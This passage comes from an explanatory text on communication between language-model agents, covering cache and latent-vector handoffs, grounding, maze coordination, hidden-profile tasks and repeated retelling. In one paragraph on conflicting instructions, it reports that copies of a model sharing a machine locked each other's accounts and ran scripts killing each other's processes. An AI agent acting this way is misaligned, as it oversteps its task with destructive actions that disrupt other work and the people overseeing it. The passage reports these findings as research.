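Shi and colleagues think the method destroys information B needs. When they erased hidden states one position at a time, the last position mattered most in the later layers, and Ramesh and Li overwrite that position. Ramesh and Li expected the loss to do little harm because B still has its vectors for all the earlier tokens of the question. The difference in results is too large to be chance. It could come from the prompts or how each group ran the method, so the high scores need another independent test.

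In their other experiments, Ramesh and Li used two different models, because copies of the same model given the same prompt would have identical hidden states, and replacing one copy's state with the other's would change nothing. Passing a vector usually did better than a text debate, but on school math problems the debate scored 75 percent and the vector 64 percent.

### Handing over the whole cache

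With a KV cache, B can look up anything in A's context instead of relying on one vector. Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, uses caches for all communication between agents and lets them reason without writing text. In one set-up, four copies of the model work in sequence as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text.

The planner reads the question and its instructions. LatentMAS then feeds the planner's last hidden state back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token and feeding in that token's embedding. The planner repeats this for a fixed number of steps, at most 80 in the experiments. Zou and colleagues call these steps latent thoughts.

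A hidden state from the last layer doesn't look like an input embedding, so feeding it back directly would give the first layer unfamiliar numbers. LatentMAS corrects for this with an alignment matrix $W_a$. The model has one table of vectors for reading tokens, $W_{\text{in}}$, and another for scoring them, $W_{\text{out}}$. Apart from a scaling factor, $W_a$ is the matrix that minimises

$$\lVert W_{\text{out}} W_a - W_{\text{in}} \rVert^2$$

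A matrix maps each token's scoring vector as closely as possible to the same token's input embedding. A hidden state halfway between the scoring vectors for "Thursday" and "Friday" becomes roughly a mixture of the two tokens' input embeddings. The program computes the matrix once and reuses it at every step. Using the matrix raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 percent on three benchmarks.

After the planner's last latent step, the program copies the planner's keys and values from every layer, including those for its prompt and its latent thoughts. It places them before the critic's own keys and values, so the critic can attend to them as it would to earlier text. The critic then takes its own latent steps, and the program passes the critic's cache to the refiner.

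In the release example, B's attention can find the keys and values for "Thursday" when B needs them to answer a question. However, the keys and values for one token in Llama-3.1-8B take up 128 kilobytes, about 60,000 times as much as the 17 bits that identify the token.

### What the handoff preserves

Zou and colleagues call the handoff lossless based on their Theorem 3.3, which states that an agent gives the same output whether it receives the earlier agents' cache or takes in their outputs directly, meaning that the same prompt and latent vectors are run through the model again. The theorem therefore compares loading the keys and values with recomputing them. It doesn't compare the cache with a text message or show that B will find or use what A knows.

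The proof goes layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer are the same, then so are its keys and values, its attention result, and the input to the next layer. This is why KV caching works in ordinary generation, and it is correct when B continues exactly where A stopped.

The proof omits how the model encodes position. Llama and Qwen models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If A's cache fills the first 500 positions, B's tokens have to start after them, as they would in one continuous text. If B counts its tokens from the beginning, they have the same positions as tokens in A's cache, and the attention scores change.

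The proof also doesn't cover the case where B has already processed its own prompt when A's cache arrives. Suppose B's instructions say "Check the plan for errors". If B processes them after loading the cache, attention mixes A's plan into the vectors for "plan" and "errors" in every layer. If B processes them first, those vectors contain nothing from A, and adding A's cache in front later doesn't recompute them. From the second layer on, B's keys and values then differ from those it would have computed from one continuous text. Zou and colleagues describe adding A's cache in front of B's "existing" one, which would fall outside the proof if that cache already held B's prompt. Their software uses a standard interface that can load a cache before processing new tokens, which avoids the problem.

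If the positions and order are correct and the arithmetic is exact, the handoff puts B in the same state as if it had read A's whole context itself. This works for copies of the same model, but different models would need a trained adapter. B can still misuse the information, just as Chu and Shen's agents didn't always find the right entry even with the complete manual.

### Accuracy and speed

The table shows some of Zou and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B with the four agents in sequence. The text team has the same roles, but each agent passes written reasoning to the next. The last two columns show how the results change when the agents pass caches instead of text.

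| Benchmark | One agent | Text team | Cache team | Output tokens | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 81.1% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 2,324 to 860 | 1,739 to 543 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 91.0% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 2,252 to 529 | 2,059 to 703 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 4,260 to 1,555 | 1,923 to 928 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 64.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 3,695 to 1,164 | 3,628 to 1,275 |
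| HumanEval+ (programs) | 74.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 4,593 to 1,866 | 1,619 to 497 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 45,088 to 8,699 | 3,150 to 820 |

Across the benchmarks, teams that passed caches were on average about four times as fast as teams that passed text, and they produced 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens. Most of the saving comes from replacing thousands of written tokens with a few dozen latent steps, although the final agent also wrote less.

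The gains in accuracy are much smaller. Over all 60 comparisons with Qwen and Llama models, the cache team scored higher in 45, the same in 6 and lower in 9. Zou and colleagues report average gains over text of 2.8 percent for teams that work in sequence and 4.6 percent for teams in which several experts report to one summariser. The average gains calculated from their Qwen tables are only about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. On AIME, where each set has 30 problems, every gain over text is one problem.

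These experiments also differ from the case of two copies with greedy decoding because the programs sampled text at a temperature of 0.6. More importantly, all the agents work on the same question, and none has a file that the others lack. The latent steps involve no sampling, so another copy could reproduce the planner's thoughts from the question and the planner's instructions. As in the earlier example of the hour of mathematics, the message saves computation without conveying private information.

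Zou and colleagues also tested agents that reason in text but pass on their caches. If a cache loses nothing, these agents should do at least as well as agents that pass on the text itself. With Qwen3-8B, they scored 90.1 percent on GSM8K, 68.0 on MBPP+ and 71.2 on MedQA, which is 1.5 to 3.8 points lower than the text team in the table. Chance could explain some of this difference, but the results are not evidence that passing on caches raises accuracy by itself. The advantage appeared only when the agents also reasoned in latent steps.

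People can't read a latent thought, so Zou and colleagues added a mode in which each agent also writes a text from the same context. They checked 100 of these texts against the final answers. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and wrong in 18 of the 20 cases where the answer was wrong. The texts are therefore useful for finding errors, although an agent could still think something that its text doesn't show.

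### Sending part of the cache

If the benefit came from transferring the whole cache, leaving out part of it should reduce that benefit. Shi and colleagues' method, KVComm, sends the keys and values from only some layers. Agent A reads a document without knowing the question. Agent B has the question and receives the keys and values from the selected layers, and its own tokens are positioned after those of A's document.

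The program chooses the layers by measuring the attention from B's question to A's document in each layer, and for some models it also favours the middle layers. One example is enough to choose the layers, which the program then uses for the whole benchmark.

The table gives the results for two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how closely the words of B's answer match those of the correct answer. HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several passages, and MultiFieldQA uses long documents.

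| What B receives | Countries | Tip Sheets | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| A's messages in a text debate | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 30% of layers, random | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 30% of layers, selected | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 50% of layers, selected | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
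| 70% of layers, random | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 70% of layers, selected | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| The full document as text | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Passing half the layers was enough to match the full document on the two simple games and come close on MultiFieldQA, but performance on MuSiQue was still much lower. The choice of layers mattered a lot when 30 percent were passed, but at 70 percent, random layers did better than selected ones on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. B therefore doesn't need the complete cache, though how much it needs depends on the task.

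B does poorly at 30 percent even though those layers probably still identify A's document. SipIt can recover a prompt from the hidden states of one layer, and 30 percent of Llama-3.1-8B is ten layers. Keys and values differ from hidden states, but they are computed from them and can hold far more information than is needed to identify a token. If they do identify the document, the remaining ambiguity is close to zero, and B still can't answer because its layers normally work with keys and values at every depth. With two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, sending 30 percent of the layers lowered the HotpotQA score to 0.06, compared with 0.19 when B received nothing.

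The comparison with a text debate favours the cache on long documents, because in the debate A has to summarise the document in at most 256 tokens per turn without knowing what B will be asked. Chu and Shen's agents had the same problem with the repair manual, and A could avoid it by forwarding the document or letting B send the question first. Text sometimes won on simple tasks, where A can easily tell what matters. With two copies of Falcon3-7B, a debate scored 0.38 on Countries, while passing the cache from 70 percent of the layers scored 0.23.

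Forwarding the document as text remains the strongest simple alternative to KVComm, whose main advantage is that it requires less computation. Shi and colleagues report 2.5 to 6 times less than when B processes the document itself. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the connection between the agents, since the key-value data for even half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers takes up 64 kilobytes per token.

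### Does the content of the cache matter?

Agent B might do better with agent A's cache for reasons unrelated to what the cache contains. For example, B may take more steps or follow different instructions. A simple control would be to give B a cache from an unrelated question. If B improved just as much, the improvement couldn't come from A's work on the original question.

Such a control matters less for Countries, because B can't guess where Alice is and scores close to zero without communication. When B gets the country right with A's cache, the information must have come from A. The random layers in KVComm are a different control, since they contain part of the right document. They show that attaching ten arbitrary layers isn't enough, but not what an irrelevant cache would do.

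The control matters more for LatentMAS, because each agent already has the question and could solve it alone. Zou and colleagues vary how the agents reason and how they pass on the result, but don't swap in caches from other questions. So the improvement over a single agent could come partly from the additional steps and the role instructions. The text team, which has the same steps and instructions, improved nearly as much on most benchmarks.

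## Same weights, different prompts and memory

If A gives B its cache, B gets everything in A's context. But most agents send each other only text, so B has to use its own context to work out what A meant, and that context may contain different instructions, different notes and older facts.

### Common ground

People face this problem in every conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. Knowledge that two people share is mutual only if each also knows that the other has it. Suppose A and B have each opened the release file and found the new date, Thursday, but neither knows that the other has looked. If A writes "The new date suits the testers", B can't be sure that A means Thursday and not a later change that B has missed.

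If $K_A\,p$ stands for "A knows $p$", then "both know $p$" means $K_A\,p$ and $K_B\,p$. "Both know that both know $p$" adds $K_A K_B\,p$ and $K_B K_A\,p$, and full mutual knowledge adds every longer chain. People don't check an infinite list. Clark and Brennan argue that people stop when speaker and listener both believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes.

Grounding is the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan point out that Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it. Listeners usually show this by an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", by a fitting reply, or by continuing to pay attention. An agent that communicates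 by text can't see whether its partner looks puzzled, so it can rely only on acknowledgements and replies.

If both agents know that they run the same model, each can assume the other knows whatever the model learned in training. This assumption doesn't cover anything in their contexts, and an agent's prompt may not specify which model its partner runs on.

### One sentence, two readings

Suppose A checks the release file two days in a row, finds Thursday both times, and writes to B, "The date hasn't changed." B last checked the file before the release moved from Tuesday to Thursday, and still has Tuesday in its notes. B receives the message intact and understands each word as A does, but becomes more confident that the release is on Tuesday.

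Shared weights don't prevent this, because each copy reads the message in its own context. The two readings are guaranteed to match only if the contexts agree on whatever the reading depends on, which here is the last date each agent saw.

A left out the date because it was obvious from A's own context. *Contributing to Discourse*, a paper on human conversation, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that speakers assume their audience presupposes everything they themselves presuppose. The paper adds that people's presuppositions differ, though usually not drastically. But two copies of a model can have contexts with almost nothing in common. If A rereads its message to check that it is clear, the message will seem complete because the file is still in A's context. A better check would be to show the message to a fresh copy that has only the shared context.

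### Two copies in a maze

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse copies of a model do when each has half the information. They gave two agents the same maze, a 6×6 grid in which about 30 percent of the cells were walls and the shortest route usually took seven to nine steps. Each agent's map hid a random half of the cells, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked, but they had to agree on each move and had at most 50 turns.

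A team's score was the fraction of the route that it completed. If the shortest route has $a$ steps and the team's last valid position is $b$ steps from the goal, the score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

A team that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. Because the agents chose their own format, a third model, GPT-4.1, extracted the agreed moves from the transcript. Davidson and colleagues' program then tried many ways of reading the coordinates and used the most favourable one.

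For comparison, each of the 32 models solved mazes alone, 100 times with the complete map and 100 times with both half-maps in one prompt. About half the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did significantly worse with the two halves. Each model then played 100 games with a copy of itself, and almost all did reliably worse than they had alone. The table shows eight of these pairings.

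| Model, paired with its own copy | Average score | Mazes fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

The solo test with two half-maps is the important comparison because the single agent had exactly the information that the pair had between them. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the pair also had a harder task. It had to agree on every step, while a solo agent submitted a whole route and could revise it once. Most conversations took 20 to 40 short messages, so running out of room doesn't explain the gap. The instructions also told the agents that the game was timed and to hurry, which may have discouraged some of them from checking.

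Davidson and colleagues note that most of the hosted models they used aren't deterministic, but even with greedy decoding each agent would have had only half the map.

GPT-5 lost almost no performance when working with a copy of itself, and its few failures came from how the program read its answers. It also did nearly as well on the larger 8×8 and 10×10 mazes, where the other strong models Davidson and colleagues tested got considerably worse. Copies of a model can therefore do this task almost perfectly, although most of the models tested did not.

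### Row or column

One game between two copies of Grok-3 went wrong because of notation. The start was in row 1, column 1, with an open cell to its right and a wall cell below it.

| Cell | As (row, column) | As (column, row) | Agent 1's map | Agent 2's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | open | hidden |
| Below the start | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | hidden | wall |

Agent 1 wrote its coordinates as (row, column) but didn't say so. It listed (1, 2) as clear and suggested moving right. It also listed (2, 1) as clear, which was a mistake because its map didn't show that cell.

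Agent 2 wrote (column, row), so it reported the wall below the start as being at (1, 2). It rejected the move to the right and proposed moving down to (2, 1), relying on Agent 1's claim that this cell was clear.

Agent 1 now treated the cell on the right as a wall, although its own map showed it as open. It reasoned that a cell is blocked if either map shows a wall there, apologised for its suggestion and agreed with the other copy to move down, into a wall.

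Both agents had stated the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), but this didn't reveal the mismatch because those coordinates mean the same cells in either notation. Swapping the two numbers matters only for the 30 cells that aren't on the diagonal. The agents would have noticed the problem if they had compared one of those cells in words, such as "the cell to the right of the start".

If Agent 1 considers the two notations equally likely, it has one bit of uncertainty about which one Agent 2 chose. Agent 1 could have worked out the notation, because Agent 2's report contradicted Agent 1's map under (row, column) but not under (column, row). This is the same kind of test as comparing Thursday with Friday in the release example, but Agent 1 didn't run it. Agent 2 had the same weights as Agent 1 but picked the other notation, in a context that contained a different map and Agent 1's message.

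### Who speaks first

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models, with at least 50 games for each pairing and order. The table gives average scores.

| Model X | Model Y | X with its copy | Y with its copy | Mixed, X starts | Mixed, Y starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Grok-3-mini | GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
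| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

A copy wasn't usually the best partner. Weak models did much better with a strong model than with a copy, although two weak models from different companies did slightly worse together than either did with its copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did better together than either did with its copy when Gemini started. Claude's score with its copy is probably too low, because the two sometimes explored separately, which the grading program couldn't track. At other times they got stuck asking each other to confirm a move they had already made.

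In most pairings, the team did better when the stronger model started. When o3 starts, it describes its map cell by cell, names the coordinate system and asks about particular hidden cells, and GPT-4.1-mini copies these conventions. When GPT-4.1-mini starts with "Shall we move right?", o3 partly adopts that style and discusses one step at a time.

Davidson and colleagues found that copies disagreed less often than different models did, with an odds ratio of 0.60 after adjusting for the models' strength and family. At that ratio, if half the games between different models included a disagreement, about 38 percent of games between copies would. When copies did disagree, they were about as likely as other pairs to be arguing over strategy or notation (odds ratio 0.97).

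Agreement can also mean that nobody noticed a problem, so this doesn't show that copies understand each other better. The Grok-3 agents settled their conflict politely and agreed on the wrong move. Disagreements were also less common when a weak model started than when a medium one did, although weak models certainly didn't understand each other better. That difference could be chance. In another game, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a cell a wall, and Grok-3-mini objected that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed it as open. Gemini reread its map and corrected itself, which saved the game.

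### The value of a good opening

To see whether grounding predicts success, Davidson and colleagues had language models annotate games from 53 pairings, 50 from each. They gave every game a grounding score between 0 and 1:

$$X = \frac{1}{8}\left(R + \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{3} I_{i,j}\right)$$

$I_{i,j}$ is 1 if agent $i$ took step $j$. The three steps are agreeing on the start and goal, sharing its map, and merging the two maps. $R$ is 2 if the agents combined their maps at the beginning, 1 if they did so bit by bit, and 0 if they never did. Across the 53 pairings, the grounding score correlated with the maze score at 0.69. Planning more than three moves ahead added about 0.24 points in games with full grounding and nothing in games without any grounding, which makes sense because a plan is no use if it runs through cells the agents can't see.

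This correlation could arise because stronger models both ground more and solve more. Davidson and colleagues controlled for model strength using their own tiers, but they describe the results as predictive patterns, not proof of causation.

Their relay experiment gives better evidence. They let o3 write the opening message to a weak model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weak model for the rest of the game. o3 had seen only its own half of the maze when it wrote, so it couldn't give away the route. With GPT-4.1-mini as the weak model, two copies scored 0.39, and a game that o3 started and stayed in scored 0.77. The opening message alone closed much of that gap. It worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite too. Bringing o3 in after two weak copies had started badly helped less the longer the copies had been talking.

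The weak copies could evidently cooperate once somebody had fixed the notation and filled in half the map. The swap didn't change their weights, so something had been missing from their contexts.

### Facts that nobody mentions

The maze agents knew that each of them had only part of the map, but agents often don't know this. Psychologists have long used hidden-profile tasks to study the same situation in people. In these tasks, the facts everyone has point to the wrong choice, and the facts that would correct it are spread across the group. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026), a paper on managing such discussions between agents, human groups talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows.

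Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its own models in August 2026. Four agents running the same model discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85 percent of the time with Claude Mythos 5 and 17 to 36 percent of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the copies could all judge the evidence if they had it.

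If a majority means at least three of four votes, four agents voting by coin toss would reach a majority for the better option 31 percent of the time. The weaker groups did about as well as chance or worse because the shared facts misled them. Anthropic attributes the failures to agents either never mentioning their private facts or mentioning them but giving way when the others already agree.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, show how hard it can be to recognise a decisive fact. In one of their tasks, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

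- the river is just below the level of the bridge
- a dam upstream is about to release water
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel
- a large fire is blocking the supply truck.

The water level seems harmless to an agent that hasn't heard about the dam. Together, the four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, where there is still a driveway. No agent can tell from its own context that its fact matters. This is the same problem as in the repair manual example, except that here no agent knows there is a question to ask.

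Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents solved with full information and failed without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67 percent, and its agents tended to point out when another agent had written something new to them. On three tasks that the researchers also gave to people, human groups chose correctly 38.5 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 groups 23.3 percent.

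Longer discussions didn't fix this. GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds and got worse with 20. Larger groups also did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 points with three agents and by less than one point with seven. However, Li and colleagues tested most group sizes on only a handful of tasks.

Anthropic's newer result suggests that better models can learn to do this. Anthropic's test has two options and uses different scenarios, so we can't compare its 85 percent directly with the scores of the older models that Li and colleagues tested.

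### Which differences in context matter

The agents discussed so far differed mainly in the facts they held, but their contexts can also differ in their instructions, how much of the conversation they still have, and what they have stored in memory.

A role prompt can change how copies of a model treat each other's messages even when it adds no facts. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to act as an adversarial dissenter, accuracy rose from 23 to 49 percent. The same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89 to 31 percent. A dissenter can stop a group from settling too early, but it can also disrupt a discussion that was going well. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build a game, assigning teams or naming one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad in every version.

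Conflicting instructions do far more harm. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program on one machine, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing the other agents' processes. Each copy would presumably have acted as its rivals did given their instructions, so asking "what would make me act like this?" could have led it to the right explanation. Even so, 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

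When a conversation outgrows the context window, the program has to drop or summarise part of it, often starting with the oldest messages, where agents tend to set their conventions. If the maze agents had agreed on (row, column) in their first messages and one of them later lost those messages, the notation would be ambiguous again, but the other agent would still think it was settled. A summary may keep the decision to move right but omit which notation was in use.

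Agents that store their own notes can use the same name for different things. If they are told to "use the same format as last time", each agent searches its own memory, and the searches may return different occasions. Neither agent has a reason to ask which occasion was meant, because each has found a good answer.

**Stale facts.** "The date hasn't changed" failed because B's note was out of date. B can't detect this from the note alone, since an old fact and a current one look the same unless someone recorded when each was true. "As of Monday noon the date is Thursday" would have worked with either history. These last three cases are based on reasoning about how agents work, not on experiments.

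The closest evidence comes from records of working systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) collected more than 1,600 transcripts from seven popular multi-agent programs and sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. One category is misalignment between agents, which *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark built on this work, describes as agents failing to track, interpret or respond to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions.

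*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy to classify agents' failures, attributes 32.3 percent of them to the whole category. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8 points, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9 and withholding information for 0.8. The largest part, 13.2 points, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own actions, which has little to do with communication. Lost conversation history belongs to another category and accounts for 2.8 percent of failures.

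Agents seem to withhold information rarely in these transcripts, but withholding was a main cause of failure in the hidden-profile tests. The tasks differ, and withholding is also hard to spot in a transcript. An annotator has to notice that an agent knew something useful and never mentioned it, whereas the experimenter in a hidden-profile test already knows which facts each agent was given.

### Retelling a message many times

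In a longer chain, A tells B, B tells C, and C has only B's version. If each agent sees nothing but the message before it, no later message can contain more information about the private state than an earlier one:

$$I(S;M_n) \le I(S;M_{n-1}) \le \dots \le I(S;M_1)$$

Small losses compound over many retellings, as they do with flipped tokens. A fact with a 98 percent chance of surviving each retelling has only a 36 percent chance of surviving fifty.

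Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested this by having a model translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In the main experiment, every translator was a copy of the same model. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check how many of the original facts remained.

In one news story, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. After an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had translated the story into Thai and back ten times, it was about a bus that received a $50,000 fine over a falling rock. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation, and it included an explosion. Each version is fluent, so an agent that received only the last one would have no reason to doubt it.

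On news texts, Llama's average rate of factual loss was more than four times as high through Thai as through French. Mistral, a slightly smaller model, lost facts faster than Llama in both languages. When the two models took turns at random, the chain through French did slightly worse than either model alone, while the chain through Thai did worse than Llama and a little better than Mistral. Model quality therefore seems to matter more than whether the models are the same. When the task was to rephrase the text in English, mixed chains lost more than either model alone, but that test used only 30 documents.

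Mohamed and colleagues had Llama repeatedly translate 30 texts into French and back at five temperatures. At a temperature of one millionth, which is effectively greedy decoding, the texts lost a few facts in the first two rounds and hardly any after that. At temperature 1, they kept losing facts throughout.

A likely reason is that a round of deterministic translation always gives the same output for the same text. Once a round returns its input unchanged, every later round will too, whereas sampling gives each round a new chance to change something. Greedy decoding therefore limited the errors, but it didn't correct those from the first two rounds, which the copies will now repeat exactly.

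Stricter instructions, such as those forbidding agents to add, omit or change any detail, also preserved more facts. Agents can avoid most of the problem by forwarding the original text with their comments, since the inequality applies only when each agent has nothing but the previous version.

### Remedies and their effects

Li and colleagues tried several ways of getting agents to share their private facts. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23 to 37 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47 percent. The researchers then changed the procedure itself on 18 tasks.

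| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchange, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| A program adds all of an agent's facts to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the exchange rounds, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and one reason the current favourite might be wrong. Before voting, it had to summarise the strongest evidence and what was still uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved from 4.3 to 74.3 percent with the same procedure.

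The gains may be smaller in general than they look here. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 percent with ordinary discussion on the full benchmark, so 17.3 percent is an unusually low starting point. The high scores in the last row are more informative, because they show that the agents could use the facts almost perfectly once everyone had them. A summary can't raise scores this way if the agents never mention the facts.

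Putting every fact in a shared record works well when each agent has a few sentences to contribute. This is harder for an agent that has read hundreds of pages, so it helps to let the agent that needs information ask for it first, as Chu and Shen found with the repair manual. A shared record also helps agents correct later mistakes. Grok-3-mini could correct Gemini only because Gemini's map was still in the conversation.

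An explicit schema addresses differences in notation. The relay experiment is the best measurement of its value, although o3's opening message also shared its map and asked questions. A schema for the release example could require a project name, a date and the time the sender last checked that date. B would then have seen at once that A's date was newer than its own.

Read-back is the oldest of these methods. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a caller gives the book number "F six two", the listener repeats it, and the caller confirms it. None of these experiments measured read-back between agents by itself, but the maze shows one of its limits. If Agent 1 had repeated "a wall at (1, 2)", Agent 2 would have confirmed it, and they would still have meant different cells. Repeating the words checks that the text arrived, which software already does reliably. To check the meaning, the receiver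 has to rephrase the message. If Agent 1 had asked "so the cell to the right of the start is a wall?", Agent 2 could have answered that the wall was in the cell below the start.

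## Different weights

The two Grok-3 agents in the maze misread each other's coordinates even though they had the same weights. In deployed systems, the agents' weights may also differ. A hosting service may run a compressed copy of a model to save memory, a developer may give one agent extra training, or a provider may replace a model during a long job.

How much a difference in weights matters depends on how the agents use the shared model. To recompute A's output, B needs nearly the same logits as A. To continue from A's cache, B needs vectors that its layers can use. To use A's text, B only needs to be able to read the language. So as the weights diverge, we expect recomputing to fail first, continuing from the cache next, and text last.

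### From a quantised copy to another family

A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. Suppose three weights are 0.31, −0.12 and 0.07, and the copy can store only multiples of 0.1. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the original computes 0.31 − 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.28, while the copy computes 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.4. Real quantisation is finer, but it affects every layer. Deterministic serving can't remove the error because it is in the weights. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the copy will sometimes pick a different one from the original. It could still use the original's cache, since the vectors have the same sizes and nearly the same values.

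Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, can change the probabilities much more. In Rinberg and colleagues' compression experiment, text shrank to 0.09 of its original size with the right topic add-on and 0.13 with the wrong one, a difference of about 0.6 bits per token. Over 100 tokens, the model with the wrong add-on assigns the actual text a probability about $2^{60}$ times lower.

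A new release under the same name could differ from the old one by any amount, and the agents may not notice the change. Models can also be more alike than their labels indicate. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a set of published models, described as trained from different random starting weights, had actually started from the same ones.

Models of different sizes in one family usually have different numbers of layers or vectors of different lengths, so B can't load A's cache as it is. Models from different families usually also have different tokenizers, so they split the same sentence into different tokens.

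| B's model, compared with A's | Recomputing A's output | Using A's cache | Reading A's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | fails at close choices | works approximately | works |
| Fine-tuned version | usually fails | loads, but the vectors have shifted | works |
| New release, same name | may fail without warning | may load and mislead B | works |
| Another size | fails | needs a translator | works |
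| Another family | fails | needs a translator | works |

The first three rows rest mostly on reasoning about how models work. Researchers have run more experiments on models of other sizes and families, which let us check whether text is the last to fail.

### Private conventions

Language models with different weights can still communicate in text because they learned a language that already existed. Agents that invent their own signals may fail to communicate with any partner they haven't trained with.

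Hanabi agents usually learn by playing with copies of themselves, which is called self-play. Foerster and colleagues' agents used red and yellow hints to mark a partner's newest card as playable, but nothing in the rules favours those two colours. If another team reserves two of the five colours for the same signal and settles on them by chance, it will choose red and yellow only one time in ten. The other nine times, a player from one team will treat ordinary hints from the other as instructions to play a card.

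In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) call such conventions "handshakes" and note that they don't work with independently trained agents or with people. According to *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, the reinforcement-learning agents that score well in self-play do much worse in cross-play, with unfamiliar partners.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) proposes a training method that avoids these accidental choices. Suppose two players each open one of five doors and score only if they open the same one. Four doors look alike and are worth 10 points, while the fifth is marked and is worth 9. In self-play, a pair can settle on any plain door and score 10 every time. But two players from different pairs will pick the same plain door only a quarter of the time, so they average 2.5 points.

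Other-play relabels everything that looks alike for one of the players during training. It looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score against relabelled versions of itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right]$$

$J$ is the team's score and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. A plain door now scores 2.5 on average in training, because the partner's door numbers keep changing, while the marked door scores 9. Both players therefore learn to choose the marked door, even if they train separately. They score one point less with their own copies, but 6.5 more on average with strangers who trained the same way.

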